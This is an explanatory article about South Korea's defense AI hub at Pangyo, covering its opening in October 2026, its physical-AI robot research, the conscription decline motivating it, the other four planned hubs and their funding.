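# South Korea's Defense AI Research Center at Pangyo

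## What opened at Pangyo in October 2026

South Korea's Ministry of National Defense opened the Pangyo center on 12 October 2026 in Pangyo Techno Valley, a technology district just south of Seoul. The center researches physical AI, meaning AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine such as a robot or vehicle. Ajou University, a private university in nearby Suwon, runs it with the Army. It is the first to open of five planned "defense AX hubs", where a military service or the Joint Chiefs of Staff works with universities and companies on AI. AX is the Korean government's abbreviation for "AI transformation".

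Defense Minister Kang Shin-chul led the opening ceremony that afternoon. Roughly 150 officials from government agencies, universities and the defense industry attended, according to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026). The Ministry of Science and ICT, which handles civilian technology policy, and the Presidential National AI Committee both sent representatives. Kang said the hubs combine soldiers' field experience with technology from universities and companies. In the English version of his speech, he also described "a battlefield where what we think actually exists", which presumably means that an idea can now become equipment very quickly.

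Jhoo's newspaper discloses that it used generative AI to help produce the article, so a second account is useful. 오 (2026), writing for the Korean news agency Newspim that afternoon, gave the same minister, place and date in *국방부, 첫 '국방 AX 거점' 판교에 개소… "피지컬 AI 허브로"* and also described Pangyo as the first of five hubs. Only Jhoo gives the figure of 150 guests.

The ministry wants the center to collect and store data for training humanoid robots and multilegged robots, many of which look like large dogs. Once trained, the robots are to carry supplies into dangerous areas, dispose of explosives and clear mines. The ministry expects them to make units more efficient and reduce the number of soldiers doing dangerous tasks, according to *韩国启用首个军事人工智能基地 在国防领域应用相关技术* (2026), a short report from the Chinese service of the Russian state outlet Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社). Jhoo also cites the shrinking number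 of young men available for conscription as a motive.

Accounts of the robots' jobs differ slightly. All include explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), which means finding, making safe and removing bombs and shells. Jhoo also lists reconnaissance for hazardous chemicals but doesn't mention carrying supplies. These are all support jobs that don't require the robot to fire a weapon, so the phrase "next-generation combat systems" in Jhoo's headline somewhat overstates the missions described in the article. The jobs are also goals, since Jhoo describes the opening as the start of a project to train such robots and reports no demonstration of a trained one.

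### What AX and physical AI mean

The X in AX stands for "transformation", as it does in DX (digital transformation). Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Institute of Economic Science and Technology Signs MOU with Army* defines AX in the armed forces as using AI to change how work is done in military organizations, weapon systems, logistics and administration. That definition is broad enough to cover both software that sorts personnel files and software that steers a drone.

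The ministry uses the term just as widely. At a review meeting in November 2025, officials under the previous defense minister, Ahn Gyu-back, reaffirmed their commitment to "defense AX" (Ministry of National Defense, *Preparing for the future battlefield through innovation and cooperation*, 2025). By August 2026 the ministry was launching 20 projects under the same label, in fields including drones, healthcare and cybersecurity (Kim, *Launching Drones via Tactical Phones and Conducting Joint Operations with AI Interpretation*, 2026). The Pangyo center is therefore one part of a much larger program, most of which does not involve robots.

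Physical AI is narrower. A robot that uses it takes in camera images and readings from its joints, works out a movement and makes it, then repeats the process as the scene changes, many times a second. A person can catch a mistake in a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but a robot acts on its own mistakes immediately, which could be dangerous beside an unexploded shell. Training data is also harder to get. The internet holds an enormous amount of text but no comparable collection of recordings of legged robots carrying loads over broken ground, which helps explain why the ministry puts data collection first in its plans for Pangyo.

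Definitions of physical AI vary. *Corea del Sur impulsa la integración de sistemas de uso militar*, from Argentina's national defense university (UNDEF), defines it as robotic and unmanned systems when describing South Korea's forces. This would include drones and crewless boats as well as walking robots. The Pangyo center's stated program focuses on humanoid and multilegged machines.

Both terms began outside the military. In January 2026 a project group in the southwest of the country announced plans for an "AX industry ecosystem" centered on physical AI and showed inspectors its early results in a manufacturing laboratory, according to Jeonbuk National University's *Jeonbuk Launches Full-Scale AX Industry Based on Physical AI* (2026). The overlap with industry suits the defense ministry, which hopes to adapt civilian software and robots for the front line instead of developing everything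 itself.

### The site

Pangyo Techno Valley is in Seongnam, a city in Gyeonggi Province, which surrounds Seoul. People often call it Korea's Silicon Valley because large technology companies, startups and research laboratories cluster there.

Provincial officials had worked to bring the Army to this area. On 4 March 2026 a Gyeonggi development institute signed an agreement at the Pangyo Startup Campus with the Army and two defense institutes, KRIT and KIDA. They aimed to establish an Army AX hub somewhere in the province, and it opened seven months later. The plan also included gradually opening military data to private companies. Asia Business Daily translates KRIT's name as the Agency for Defense Development (ADD), but ADD is a separate body, the state weapons research agency in Daejeon. KRIT plans and manages defense research.

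The center covers about 350 pyeong (1,160 square meters), according to 김 (2026) in *국방 기술 개발 10년서 2년으로…성남·판교가 이끈다*, a report for the technology news site ZDNet Korea. Though small, it is the largest of the five hubs. It has separate areas for military and civilian researchers, its own AI processors, and a secure zone where civilian researchers may train models on military data.

A floor of that size suits computers, simulators and a few robots. Realistic trials of mine clearance or of carrying supplies across a hillside will need land elsewhere, presumably the Army's.

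Professor Noh Byeong-hee, dean of Ajou's graduate school of information and communication, heads the center. On 10 November 2026, four weeks after the opening, he signed a cooperation agreement there with a defense technology and security association (방, 2026, *국방혁신기술보안협회, 아주대 군산학 AX 협력센터와 협력*). The association will advise the center on defense policy and on testing its technology in battlefield conditions, and the two will hold joint workshops. The association's chairman, former defense minister Jeong Kyeong-doo, said he hoped the hub would keep serving the ministry's plans beyond five years, which suggests that the present arrangement has a five-year term.

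For now the center is a small military presence in a civilian business district. Seongnam's city government would like more defense industry around it. In November 2026 the city agreed with the arms manufacturer LIG D&A on a research complex in another part of the city, which would cover about 60,000 square meters, about fifty times the center's floor area. Construction is due to begin in 2028, and the company has promised to move its headquarters to Seongnam within a year of completion.

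### One center, several names

The center has at least five names in Korean sources, all of which appear in the two ZDNet Korea articles by 방 and 김.

| Name in English | Korean name | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Army Pangyo AX hub | 육군 판교 AX 거점 | 방 |
| Ajou University Military-Industry-Academia AX Cooperation Center | 아주대학교 군·산·학 AX 협력센터 | 방 |
| Army AI transformation (AX) hub center | 육군 AI 전환(AX) 거점 센터 | 방 |
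| Pangyo defense AI transformation (AX) hub center | 판교 국방 AI 전환(AX) 거점센터 | 김 |
| Pangyo Army AX cooperation center | 판교 육군AX협력센터 | 김 |

"Cooperation center" and "Army Pangyo AX hub" refer to the same place. Both reporters name Noh as its head, Ajou as the lead body and 12 October as the opening date. 방 places the university's "cooperation center" inside the hub, so the first name strictly refers to an organization and the second to the site it occupies, but people use them interchangeably.

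The hubs probably have two names because of how the government set them up. The defense ministry and IITP, a state body that manages technology projects, pay for the hubs' shared infrastructure through a training program for defense AI specialists. *한남대, 268억 규모 '국방 AI 인재양성사업' 주관기관 선정* (양, 2026) reported in June that the project's official title uses the term "military-industry-academia cooperation centers", but the article also calls the five sites "defense AX hubs". A university that answers to the program has reason to use the official term, while a general talking about the Army's plans has reason to call them "defense AX hubs".

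The Korean word for hub, *geojeom*, can also mean a foothold or a base, and foreign reports translated it as "base". *В Южной Корее создали первую армейскую ИИ-базу* (2026), from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости, announced the country's first "army AI base", a phrase that suggests a military compound more than an office district. Sputnik's Chinese report also calls it a base and wrongly puts it in Pohang, a port on the southeast coast, most likely because someone confused the two similar place names.

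### In what sense Pangyo is the first

Most of the coverage called the center a first, but the reports disagree about what it was the first of. 오's headline makes the narrowest claim, correctly calling Pangyo the first defense AX hub. The second hub opened sixteen days later. The Air Force and the Seoul city government opened it at the Seoul AI Hub on 28 October, according to 이데일리's *서울시·공군, AI 국방 협력 거점 가동…2030년까지 AX 과제 연 5개 발굴* (2026).

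Jhoo's headline goes further and calls Pangyo Korea's first defense AI center. This is wrong, though the article itself correctly describes Pangyo as the first of five hubs. The ministry had already founded the Defense AI Center in April 2024, at ADD in Daejeon, 139 kilometers south of Seoul. The defense minister at the time, Shin Won-sik, also attended that ceremony, together with the science minister, Lee Jong-ho. About 110 civilian and military staff were to work there, according to *Korea launches research center in defense artificial intelligence*, a Yonhap report in The Korea Times.

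The 2024 center's staff had three tasks: to develop "manned-unmanned teaming", in which soldiers or crewed vehicles operate with drones and robots; to develop AI for battlefield situational awareness, which means helping commanders see what is happening and where; and to bring civilian AI into military use.

The last of these is also the Pangyo center's entire purpose, and the first comes close to it, since a robot that carries supplies for a platoon is a small case of manned-unmanned teaming. ADD was already doing such work before its own center existed. Its staff briefed Shin on AI-based teaming systems in January 2024. Narrowing the headline to call Pangyo the first defense center to work on AI for machines that move may therefore also be wrong.

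The Pangyo and Daejeon centers differ more clearly in how they are organized. The Daejeon center belongs to a state laboratory and began with its own research staff. A university runs the Pangyo center, which assembles teams from companies, universities and the Army as needs arise. The Pangyo center also has a narrower focus, mainly humanoid and multilegged robots, and no general mandate to work on situational awareness.

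An earlier center in the same province also brought a university and industry together on military AI. On 21 August 2026, seven weeks before the Pangyo ceremony, Myongji University and the defense AI company SIA opened a "Defense AI Center" on the university's campus in Yongin. They also want to test technology against real military missions instead of leaving it in the laboratory, according to 김 (2026), in *명지대-SIA, 국방 AI 센터 출범…"빠른 실전 배치 목표"*. The Myongji center is a joint venture of a university and a company, while Pangyo is part of a ministry program with the Army as a partner, but their similar names and aims make them easy to confuse.

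ADD has also continued to work on defense AI. By July 2026 it had a Defense AI Technology Research Institute, headed by Kwak Ki-ho, who spoke that month at a forum of IT executives in Seoul (정, 2026, *미래전 승패는 무기 아닌 데이터…국방 AX, 선택 아닌 생존의 문제*). The institute may well be the 2024 center under a new name, since the subject and parent body match closely, though it could also be a separate or larger unit. Kwak told the executives that future wars will depend less on who has the better weapon than on how fast an army can connect its data, make decisions and use scattered weapon systems as a single force. In this view robots are parts of a network, whereas the Pangyo center starts with the individual machine and the dangerous job it might take over from a soldier.

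## Why South Korea's military wants AI and robots

The main reason is a shortage of people. South Korean law requires every able-bodied man between 18 and 38 to serve, usually for 18 months, and the number of men reaching draft age has fallen sharply. Officials also cite recent wars and North Korea's weapons, though those reasons apply more directly to drones and missiles than to the robots at Pangyo.

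### The supply of soldiers

South Korea had 332,000 men aged 20 and eligible to serve in 2019, and 257,000 in 2022. The defense ministry expects 228,000 in 2035 and 120,000 in 2043, according to Park (2026) in *Should women serve?* The number had already dropped to 230,000 by 2025, Kim (2025) reported for Reuters in *South Korea's military has shrunk by 20% in six years*, so it should stay roughly level for a decade, then almost halve in eight years. Hong So-young, who heads the conscription agency, told lawmakers in October 2026 that the sharp drop would come after 2037.

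The armed forces have shrunk too, from about 690,000 in the early 2000s to 563,000 in 2019 and 450,000 in 2025. As they shrank, the military disbanded or merged 17 divisions and other large units, according to Militarnyi's *South Korea's Army Shrunk by More Than 100,000 Troops in Six Years*. The ministry considers itself 50,000 troops short. In 2023 the government repealed a law that required a standing force of 500,000.

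Low birth rates explain only part of this. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) points out that the force fell to about 450,000 in 2025, eight years earlier than the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses (KIDA) had projected in 2023. Men who turned 20 in 2025 were already 18 when KIDA published its report, so their number can hardly have surprised its researchers. More likely, the military attracted or kept fewer career soldiers than they assumed. Noncommissioned officers (NCOs), the sergeants who run small units and operate much of the equipment, account for about 21,000 of the 50,000-troop shortage.

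The number of active-duty recruits each year has also fallen, though it has barely changed since 2023, according to The Korea Daily's *mental health military exemption* (2026).

| Year | Men aged 20 | Active-duty recruits that year | Active-duty force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | 256,000 | – |
| 2019 | 332,000 | – | 563,000 |
| 2022 | 257,000 | – | – |
| 2023 | – | 187,000 | – |
| 2025 | 230,000 | 185,000 | 450,000 |
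| 2035 | 228,000 (ministry projection) | – | – |
| 2038 | – | – | under 400,000 (KIDA projection) |
| 2043 | 120,000 (ministry projection) | – | – |

### From births in 2023 to soldiers in 2043

South Korea recorded about 230,000 births in 2023. About 118,000 were boys, and nearly all of them will turn 20 in 2043. That is close to the ministry's projection of 120,000.

Fewer than 120,000 men will become ordinary conscripts, because some will fail the medical examination, do alternative service or become officers (송, 2026, *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*). In 2025 the military took in 185,000 recruits when the country had 230,000 men aged 20, a ratio of about 80 percent. Applying that ratio to 120,000 men gives about 97,000 recruits, though this is a rough estimate because some recruits are older than 20.

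Each recruit serves for about a year and a half, so the number of conscripts in uniform at any time is about one and a half times the yearly intake. That works out to 278,000 in 2025. The ministry counts 60 percent of its 450,000 troops as rank-and-file soldiers, which gives a similar total of 270,000. By 2043 the number falls to about 145,000. Unless the rules change, the military will lose nearly half its conscripts, mostly after 2035. A robotics program that starts in 2026 has about ten years to produce something useful before the steepest part of the decline.

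### From Defense Innovation 4.0 to the AX hubs

The plan to offset this loss with AI predates the present government. Under President Yoon Suk Yeol, the ministry called its modernization program Defense Innovation 4.0. In the foreword to the ministry's defense white paper, *2022 국방백서* (2023), the minister at the time listed a steep fall in available conscripts among the military's problems and promised new forces with AI at their core. A chapter on the program has sections on a staged move to AI-based combat systems that mix crewed and uncrewed equipment, a new force structure and better reserves.

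Yoon lost office after declaring martial law in December 2024, and Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025. Lee's government kept the technical goal almost word for word. When the ministry presented its new force plan to Lee in August 2026, it was still aiming for an AI-based mix of crewed and uncrewed systems.

Lee added a national AI drive. He told parliament in November 2025 that he wanted South Korea to be among the world's top three AI powers. He proposed spending 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) on AI in 2026, more than three times the previous year's amount, according to eNCA's *South Korea to triple AI spending, boost defence budget*. The government's AI Action Plan of February 2026 includes defense among its 12 strategic areas.

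The Ministry of National Defense turned this into specific programs at its review meeting on 18 November 2025. Defense Minister Ahn Gyu-back chaired the meeting, and about 30 officials attended, including each service's vice chief of staff and the head of the presidential AI council's defense subcommittee. The ministry said its short-term projects include the AX hub initiative, the training of AI specialists, and AX Sprint, a program to turn civilian AI products into military ones quickly. Its longer-term plans include AI "combat staff" to assist commanders.

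Ahn said the military had to restructure its units, personnel and weapons together to cope with falling troop numbers, and that AI was "no longer optional". The officials also discussed giving companies better access to military data, which later became part of the Pangyo center's work.

The November meeting mostly confirmed an existing initiative, because the government had already included 19.5 billion won for the hubs, officially called cooperation centers, in the 2026 budget proposal it sent to parliament that September. The proposal also set aside 60 billion won for AX Sprint and 6.1 billion won for AI surveillance cameras, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Next Year's Defense Budget Sees Largest Increase in 7 Years*.

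### How much money goes to AI

The military's exact spending on AI is hard to determine. The ministry's 2026 proposal gave no full breakdown, although funding for projects explicitly labelled as AI was due to rise by more than 20 percent (MLex, *South Korea eyes sharp rise in funding for AI projects*, 2025). *내년 국방예산 72조6559억 확정* (이, 2026) gives the best later figure, putting spending on AI and on mixed crewed and uncrewed systems at 496.8 billion won in 2026, rising by 45 percent to 721.3 billion won in 2027.

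That is fast growth from a small base, from about 0.7 percent of the defense budget in 2026 to about 1 percent in 2027. The total also depends on what is counted. The government's own proposal for 2027 included robots and drones, and that total rose from 800 billion to 1.2 trillion won (최, 2026, *국방비, 73조⋯KF-21 예산 두배·핵잠 예산 첫 반영*).

Two items in the 2027 plans directly concern Pangyo. The final budget has 28.5 billion won for new trials of physical AI in transport, base security and the handling of hazardous materials. The ministry chose these areas because it expects machines to save the most labor there. The proposal also had 169.9 billion won for robots that detect and remove explosives, nearly nine times the 2026 allocation for all the hubs. The ministry evidently plans to spend heavily on these robots without waiting for Pangyo's research.

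### Recent wars and North Korea

In July 2026, Kwak Ki-ho of ADD cited the war between the United States and Iran and the war in Ukraine in arguing for data and networks, 정 reported.

The ministry's drone plans seem to reflect a similar view of modern war. The ministry wants more than 20,000 cheap, expendable drones by 2030 and a drone force about thirty times its present size by 2040, though it hasn't published the current figure. In 2026 it planned to supply 11,265 commercial drones for training, so soldiers learn to use a drone much as they would a rifle.

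This is a weaker argument for humanoid robots. An army can afford to lose drones by the thousand, but a walking machine with dozens of motors is much more expensive to replace. A better reason for the military to want the robots at Pangyo is that they could keep soldiers away from shells and mines.

The ministry also worries about the size of North Korea's armed forces and about its nuclear weapons. The ministry's 2022 estimate put the North's active troops at about 1.2 million, nearly three times the South's current total. According to the 2022 white paper, the North wrote an aggressive nuclear policy into law in September 2022 and then made mass production of tactical nuclear weapons a priority for 2023. Ahn said in his New Year message for 2026 that the North had recently revealed a nuclear submarine under construction.

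Support robots do little about the nuclear threat. South Korea counters that threat mainly with its "three-axis" system, which is meant to strike missiles before launch, intercept them in flight and retaliate. The government proposed 8.9 trillion won for it in 2026, about eighteen times the amount for AI and mixed crewed and uncrewed systems. Robots matter more to the conventional balance, because the South has fewer and fewer soldiers to watch a long border.

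### Whether machines can make up for missing soldiers

The ministry's plan of August 2026 would cut the active-duty force of about 450,000 by just over 100,000 by 2040, according to NewsTomato's *2040년까지 단계적 병력 감축…국방총인력 50만 목표 2차 국방개혁 착수* (2026). The total defense workforce, which also includes civilians and standing reservists, would fall by less, from about 560,000 to 500,000. Reservists and civilians would therefore replace about 40,000 of the lost soldiers, and technology and reorganization would have to make up for the other 60,000 or so.

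The clearest reduction in manpower would come at the border. About 22,000 soldiers now guard the general outposts (GOPs), a line of positions near the Demilitarized Zone. Ahn set a target of about 6,000 by around 2040, subject to reviews at each stage. AI would detect suspicious movement and mobile troops would respond, instead of soldiers standing watch along the whole fence. That would free about 16,000 soldiers, which would help but is only about a quarter of the 60,000. The plan also depends more on surveillance equipment than on walking robots. Funding has been uneven. The government asked for 50 billion won to upgrade GOP surveillance in 2027, but 박 (2026), in *KF-21·아파치 예산 늘었는데…GOP·자폭드론은 왜 깎였나*, reported in November that GOP funding had been cut while funding for fighters and attack helicopters had increased.

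Two of the jobs planned for Pangyo's robots, bomb disposal and mine clearance, are specialist trades, so robots would probably free relatively few soldiers from them, and the benefit is mostly safety. Carrying supplies, another planned job, occupies more people, so a robot that did it reliably could save more labor.

Critics doubt that uncrewed equipment will reduce the need for troops as much as it seems, because it needs people too. *드론 30배 늘리면 병력도 줄까…'소총 대신 조종기' 軍이 바뀐다* (송, 2026) uses the example of the American MQ-9 Reaper, which has nobody on board but needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, as well as maintenance crews, a control station and a satellite link. Others have to analyze what its cameras record and defend its communications against jamming and hacking. The US Marine Corps set up a separate maintenance unit for large drones in June 2026.

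These jobs are also harder to fill than guard duty. South Korean industry was already short of about 40,000 technical workers at the end of 2024, so the military would compete with companies for the same people. Siow likewise argues in *South Korea's birth rate battles erode its military might* that advanced technology can fill only part of the gap.

The Army is responding by trying to automate support work as well. It has commissioned a study of AI that predicts equipment failures, robots that help with repairs, and autonomous warehouses and delivery vehicles, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor*. This could work, but the Army is still only studying the idea and is far from using repair robots in field workshops.

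The Reaper is also an imperfect comparison. It needs a full crew partly because people fly it remotely. One soldier might supervise several supply robots if they could navigate on their own. But a robot that needs its own operator and some of a mechanic's time may not free up any soldiers. The labor savings depend heavily on how independently the robots can work, which is the hard part of the research.

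### Other ways to fill the ranks

Longer service is the simplest alternative in theory. With 97,000 recruits a year, the military would need to keep each one for about 34 months to maintain today's 270,000 conscripts. That is close to the 36 months that men served in 1953, at the end of the Korean War, and it would take young people out of a shrinking workforce.

Lee wants to shorten ordinary service instead. He has proposed "selective enlistment", in which a man chooses between 10 months as an ordinary soldier and 36 months as an NCO with better pay. About three in ten would have to choose the longer option to keep the average at 18 months. The ministry plans to recruit 50,000 highly skilled NCOs but is reluctant to shorten ordinary service.

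Drafting women would expand the pool of potential conscripts the most, roughly doubling it in 2043 and bringing it back to about today's level. On 12 October 2026, the day the Pangyo center opened, opposition lawmakers called for a public debate on the idea. Hong replied that the government was not officially considering it. A poll that August by a think tank affiliated with the Reform Party, one of the parties raising the issue, found that six in ten adults supported drafting women. Opponents' concerns include sexual abuse in the military.

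The ministry is also tightening medical exemptions. From January 2027, it plans to make men with certain mental health conditions, including depression and post-traumatic stress disorder, enlist unless they have had a full year of treatment. Six months is currently enough for assignment to civilian service. The Military Human Rights Center, a campaign group, wants the ministry to withdraw the change. It warns of more suicides and says over 200 soldiers a month are already waiting for beds in military psychiatric wards. Soldiers who need that much care could also take up more of their commanders' time than they save.

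Reorganizing units would at least put the remaining soldiers where the military needs them most. Proposals from June 2026 would make frontline divisions at least 90 percent active-duty and use reservists to fill the battalions of divisions that mobilize only in wartime, according to NewsTomato's *2040년까지 군 간부 비율 63%·단기 장교 복무기간 단축 추진* (2026). The August plan would also merge some corps and create new brigades to guard the border.

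The ministry prefers to combine machines with more professional soldiers. Career soldiers would rise from 40 to 63 percent of the force by 2040. In a force of about 350,000, that would be roughly 220,000 career soldiers, 40,000 more than now. Lee backed a similar shift in his Armed Forces Day speech on 1 October 2026. This would partly answer the critics, since soldiers who stay for years have time to learn to run and repair robots.

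But the military already can't find enough NCOs. Lee Il-woo of the Korea Defense Network told Yi that few people apply even for short-term NCO posts, because many would rather start a civilian career. The government is raising pay to attract more applicants. A new staff sergeant will earn about 3 million won a month in 2027, and the ministry wants to raise that to about 40 million won a year by 2029.

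## The five planned hubs, their operators and their funding

At least three of the five hubs were open by early December 2026: Pangyo, Yangjae in southern Seoul, and Busan. The Army aimed to open a fourth, in Daejeon, in late October, but the opening is unconfirmed. The fifth, in the Yongsan district of central Seoul, was still a plan when Pangyo opened.

The specialties below follow Jhoo, though some of the hubs already do more than these short labels suggest.

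| Hub | Military owner | Main civilian research partner | Specialty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangyo | Army | Ajou University | Physical AI | Opened 12 October |
| Daejeon | Army | KAIST | Agentic AI | Due in late October, opening unconfirmed |
| Yongsan | Joint Chiefs of Staff | – | Command and control | Planned as of 12 October |
| Yangjae | Air Force | Seoul National University | Target recognition | Opened 28 October |
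| Busan | Navy and Marine Corps | UNIST (probably) | Maritime logistics | Open by 9 November |

### Pangyo and Daejeon

The Army has divided its two hubs by technology. Pangyo works on robots, while Daejeon will work on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, deciding what to do next and using other software. An agent might read a unit's maintenance reports, check the stock of spare parts and draft an order.

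Ajou University leads the Pangyo hub, but Army headquarters will run the Daejeon hub itself, according to 아시아뉴스통신's *대전시-육군, 방산 인공지능 전환 협력체계 구축* (2026). KAIST, a science and technology university, will develop and teach AI there. Hannam University, also in Daejeon, will install the servers and a secure zone for military data. Army headquarters may be running the Daejeon hub partly because it is just outside that city and much farther from Pangyo.

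The Daejeon hub is to occupy one building of a former police station. The city chose the site after a local cooperative of defense companies proposed it and the Army agreed. The city plans to equip a second building for testing, then renovate the main building as a support center for defense companies. A company could then develop and test software on one site, which would be harder on Pangyo's single office floor.

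Daejeon's mayor had promised a "defense AX cluster" in his election campaign, and he signed the agreement with the Army's chief of staff on 28 September 2026. The city wants to connect the hub to a new industrial zone for defense parts, where companies will work on components for guided weapons. ADD and its Defense AI Center are in Daejeon, so the Army's second hub will have more military research nearby than its first.

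### Yangjae

The Air Force hub is an enlarged and relocated version of an Air Force AI center that the Seoul city government had hosted at the Seoul AI Hub since 2024, according to 서울Pn's *서울시가 판 펼친 ‘공군AX거점’서 K방산 경쟁력 높인다* (2026). The city provided the research space, a server room and a secure zone. Seoul National University's engineering college leads the research.

By opening day the hub had selected AI startups, which were developing three kinds of model: one to draft battle plans, one to identify targets automatically, and one to track moving targets. Kim Deuk-hwa's company, 펀진 (Funzin), is building the planning model. He said it would help a commander reassign missions quickly when a battle changes, and that he wanted to cut the time for such decisions to a few seconds.

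The Air Force plans to field the models by 2030, and the city wants to help the hub find five new projects a year until then. That would be 20 to 25 projects, which is a lot for one site, so many will probably be small.

"Target recognition" describes only part of this work. The planning model is a command tool, similar to what the Joint Chiefs want to develop at Yongsan. Some overlap may be useful, because an air force plans its missions differently from a joint headquarters, but both hubs could also end up paying for similar software.

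The Air Force's chief of staff, Son Seok-rak, said he would focus on developing "AI that fights". The models at Yangjae would help decide what to attack, which raises harder questions about human control than Pangyo's support robots do.

### Busan

The Navy and Marine Corps hub is at the Busan IT Industry Promotion Agency. KNN's *부산에 해군-해병대 국방 AX 거점 들어서* reported on 9 November 2026 that the hub had opened, but did not give the opening date. It was probably open by 6 November, when the city, the Navy and the government's arms procurement agency signed a cooperation agreement there.

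Under that agreement, Busan will build data centers and other AI infrastructure, the Navy will provide real settings for trials and study how its forces would use the technology, and the procurement agency will support research and local defense companies, as 장 (2026) reported in *부산시 해군과 손잡고 해양·함정 AX 나선다*. The agreement covers warships as well as other maritime projects, so the hub's work may extend well beyond logistics.

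Busan mainly hopes to attract defense companies and laboratories, bring AI into local shipbuilding and make ship repair more efficient. It also has the country's busiest cargo port, which could be useful for testing. Busan Metropolitan City (2026) said in a press release on an earlier agreement with the Navy, signed that February, that the partners would share military data, computing power and test sites.

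UNIST, a science and technology university in nearby Ulsan, probably leads the research. UNIST's VIP Lab announced winning a five-year grant from the state technology body IITP to lead a military-industry-academia cooperation center for the Navy. The announcement places the center in "Gyeongsang", the southeastern region that includes Busan and Ulsan. The ministry's list has only one naval hub, so the center is almost certainly that hub.

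### Yongsan

The Joint Chiefs' hub is to develop AI for command and control, the systems commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. Jhoo reported that it would use classified data. Such a model might combine reports from all three services, which would explain why the Joint Chiefs, rather than any single service, own the hub.

Classified data will probably also make Yongsan the hardest hub for civilians to join. A startup can build a supply robot without knowing where the country's missile units are, but a system that helps direct those units may need their locations. Researchers would presumably need security clearances, and the Joint Chiefs would have to be careful about what companies could take away.

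### The infrastructure they share

The hubs have different research partners but share a supplier of computers and software. In June 2026 the defense ministry and IITP chose a group led by Hannam University to build and run the infrastructure at all five sites. The project formally began on 18 June at a defense data forum in Busan, according to 박 (2026) in *한남대, 268억원 규모 ‘국방 AX 거점’ 사업 선정*.

Hannam's partners are KISTI, a state institute that operates the national supercomputer; TTA, a public-interest body that sets technical standards and tests products; KT, one of the country's largest telecommunications companies; and MROD (엠아르오디펜스), a smaller defense company.

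The group will fit out the centers and install servers with Nvidia's B300 processors. It will also provide a software platform for developing, training, deploying and maintaining AI models. A common platform should make it easier for one hub to reuse another's work. For instance, if the Army in Daejeon developed a tool for labeling images, researchers at Pangyo could use it without rebuilding it for a different system.

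Besides its equipment duties, Hannam's staff will advise on AI projects, prepare raw data for training, and organize a council of military, industry and university representatives. They will also teach soldiers and defense company employees to use generative AI, which fits the purpose of the training program that funds the project.

Relying on one group for all this carries some risk, since a delay by Hannam in delivering servers or preparing data could hold up all five hubs at once. But five separate purchases would probably cost more, and each university would have to learn the military's security rules for itself.

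### What the hubs cost

Hannam's group will receive 26.8 billion won (a little under $20 million) through 2030, including 10 billion in the first year, Yang reported. Split evenly across five hubs and five years, that would be about 1.07 billion won per hub per year, though Pangyo, the largest hub, may well receive more.

The spending is also uneven over time. The first year's 10 billion won averages 2 billion per hub, presumably because the group has to buy equipment first. That leaves 16.8 billion won for the other four years, or about 840 million per hub per year. This has to cover support staff, repairs and any new equipment, so it won't pay for much expansion.

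These sums are small by the ministry's standards. The 28.5 billion won set aside for physical AI trials in 2027 is more than Hannam's group will receive over five years.

The 26.8 billion won covers only the shared infrastructure, and research funding is additional. VIP Lab's grant, for example, is separate from Hannam's, although both come from the same training program.

The proposed national budget for 2026 included 19.5 billion won for the hubs. If parliament approved that amount and Hannam's first 10 billion came out of it, 9.5 billion won remained, or roughly 1.9 billion per hub if divided equally. Most of that probably went to the universities and other institutions leading the research. A share of that size would pay for a modest team and some robots at Pangyo, but hardly for developing a new military robot from scratch, so the researchers will probably have to adapt machines that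 companies already make.

Local governments also make contributions that these figures may not include. Seoul provided the Air Force with space and a server room, Daejeon is redeveloping the police station, and Busan has promised data centers. The hubs therefore probably cost more in total than the ministry spends on them.

### After 2030

Several of these commitments end at about the same time. Hannam's funding and Seoul's plan to support five new projects a year both end in 2030, and VIP Lab's grant lasts five years. So former defense minister Jeong Kyeong-doo, whose association advises the Pangyo center, raised a real problem when he spoke of its role after the first five years, as 방 reported.

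If Pangyo closed in 2030, the Army would lose the center several years before the steepest fall in conscripts. It could still use the researchers' finished work, but robots need retraining as their tasks and equipment change, and someone would have to keep the data and skills to do it. Closing a hub would also close its secure zone, and companies could lose access to military data.

Computers are another expense that won't end in 2030. Processors bought in the first year will be about four years old by then, and probably well behind the newest ones. The ministry has begun planning a single defense AI data center to pool computing power now scattered across the services, and expects to finish the plan in the second half of 2027, according to *육·해·공에 흩어진 GPU 통합…국방AI데이터센터 밑그림 착수* (강, 2026). Hubs that could use the data center might not need to replace all their own servers. It wouldn't help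 with robots, which also need mechanics, spare parts and space for training.

Local support could help some hubs survive. In Busan, both the mayor and the Navy chief who signed the February agreement had left their posts by November, and their successors attended the signing of the new agreement. Daejeon and Seoul have also tied their hubs to plans for local industry. A city that has renovated buildings for a hub has a reason to argue for keeping it, although an agreement to cooperate doesn't guarantee a budget.

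Orders from the military would be a more secure source of money. The Air Force wants its models in service by 2030, the year Hannam's funding ends, so even a short delay could leave the Yangjae researchers looking for new support. The 2027 trials of physical AI are a good early opportunity for Pangyo. If Army units try the center's work in them and want more, the ministry will have a much stronger reason to keep funding the center after 2030.

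## How an army request becomes a research project

South Korea's military usually waits 10 to 15 years between stating a need and having equipment developed to meet it, according to Noh, the Pangyo center's director, who spoke at a forum in Seongnam on 3 December 2026. He said the center's basic aim was to cut the wait to between 18 months and two years, ZDNet Korea's 김 reported. The center hopes to do this mainly by trying out a technology before the Army commits to buying it. This speeds up the early work but leaves many of the slow decisions for later.

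### The usual route

New equipment normally goes through these stages:

1. A military service identifies a need and describes equipment that would meet it, including how well it must perform.
2. The Joint Chiefs of Staff decide whether to make this a formal requirement.
3. The defense ministry checks whether the requirement is justified and how it ranks against others.
4. The ministry adds the project to its Mid-Term Defense Plan, which sets out spending for the next five years.
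5. Officials study the feasibility of larger projects, and parliament approves money in the annual budget.
6. Engineers try out the main technologies in "exploratory development", then build a complete prototype in "system development".
7. The military tests the prototype against the requirement.
8. A company manufactures the equipment, and units put it into regular service, which the military calls fielding.

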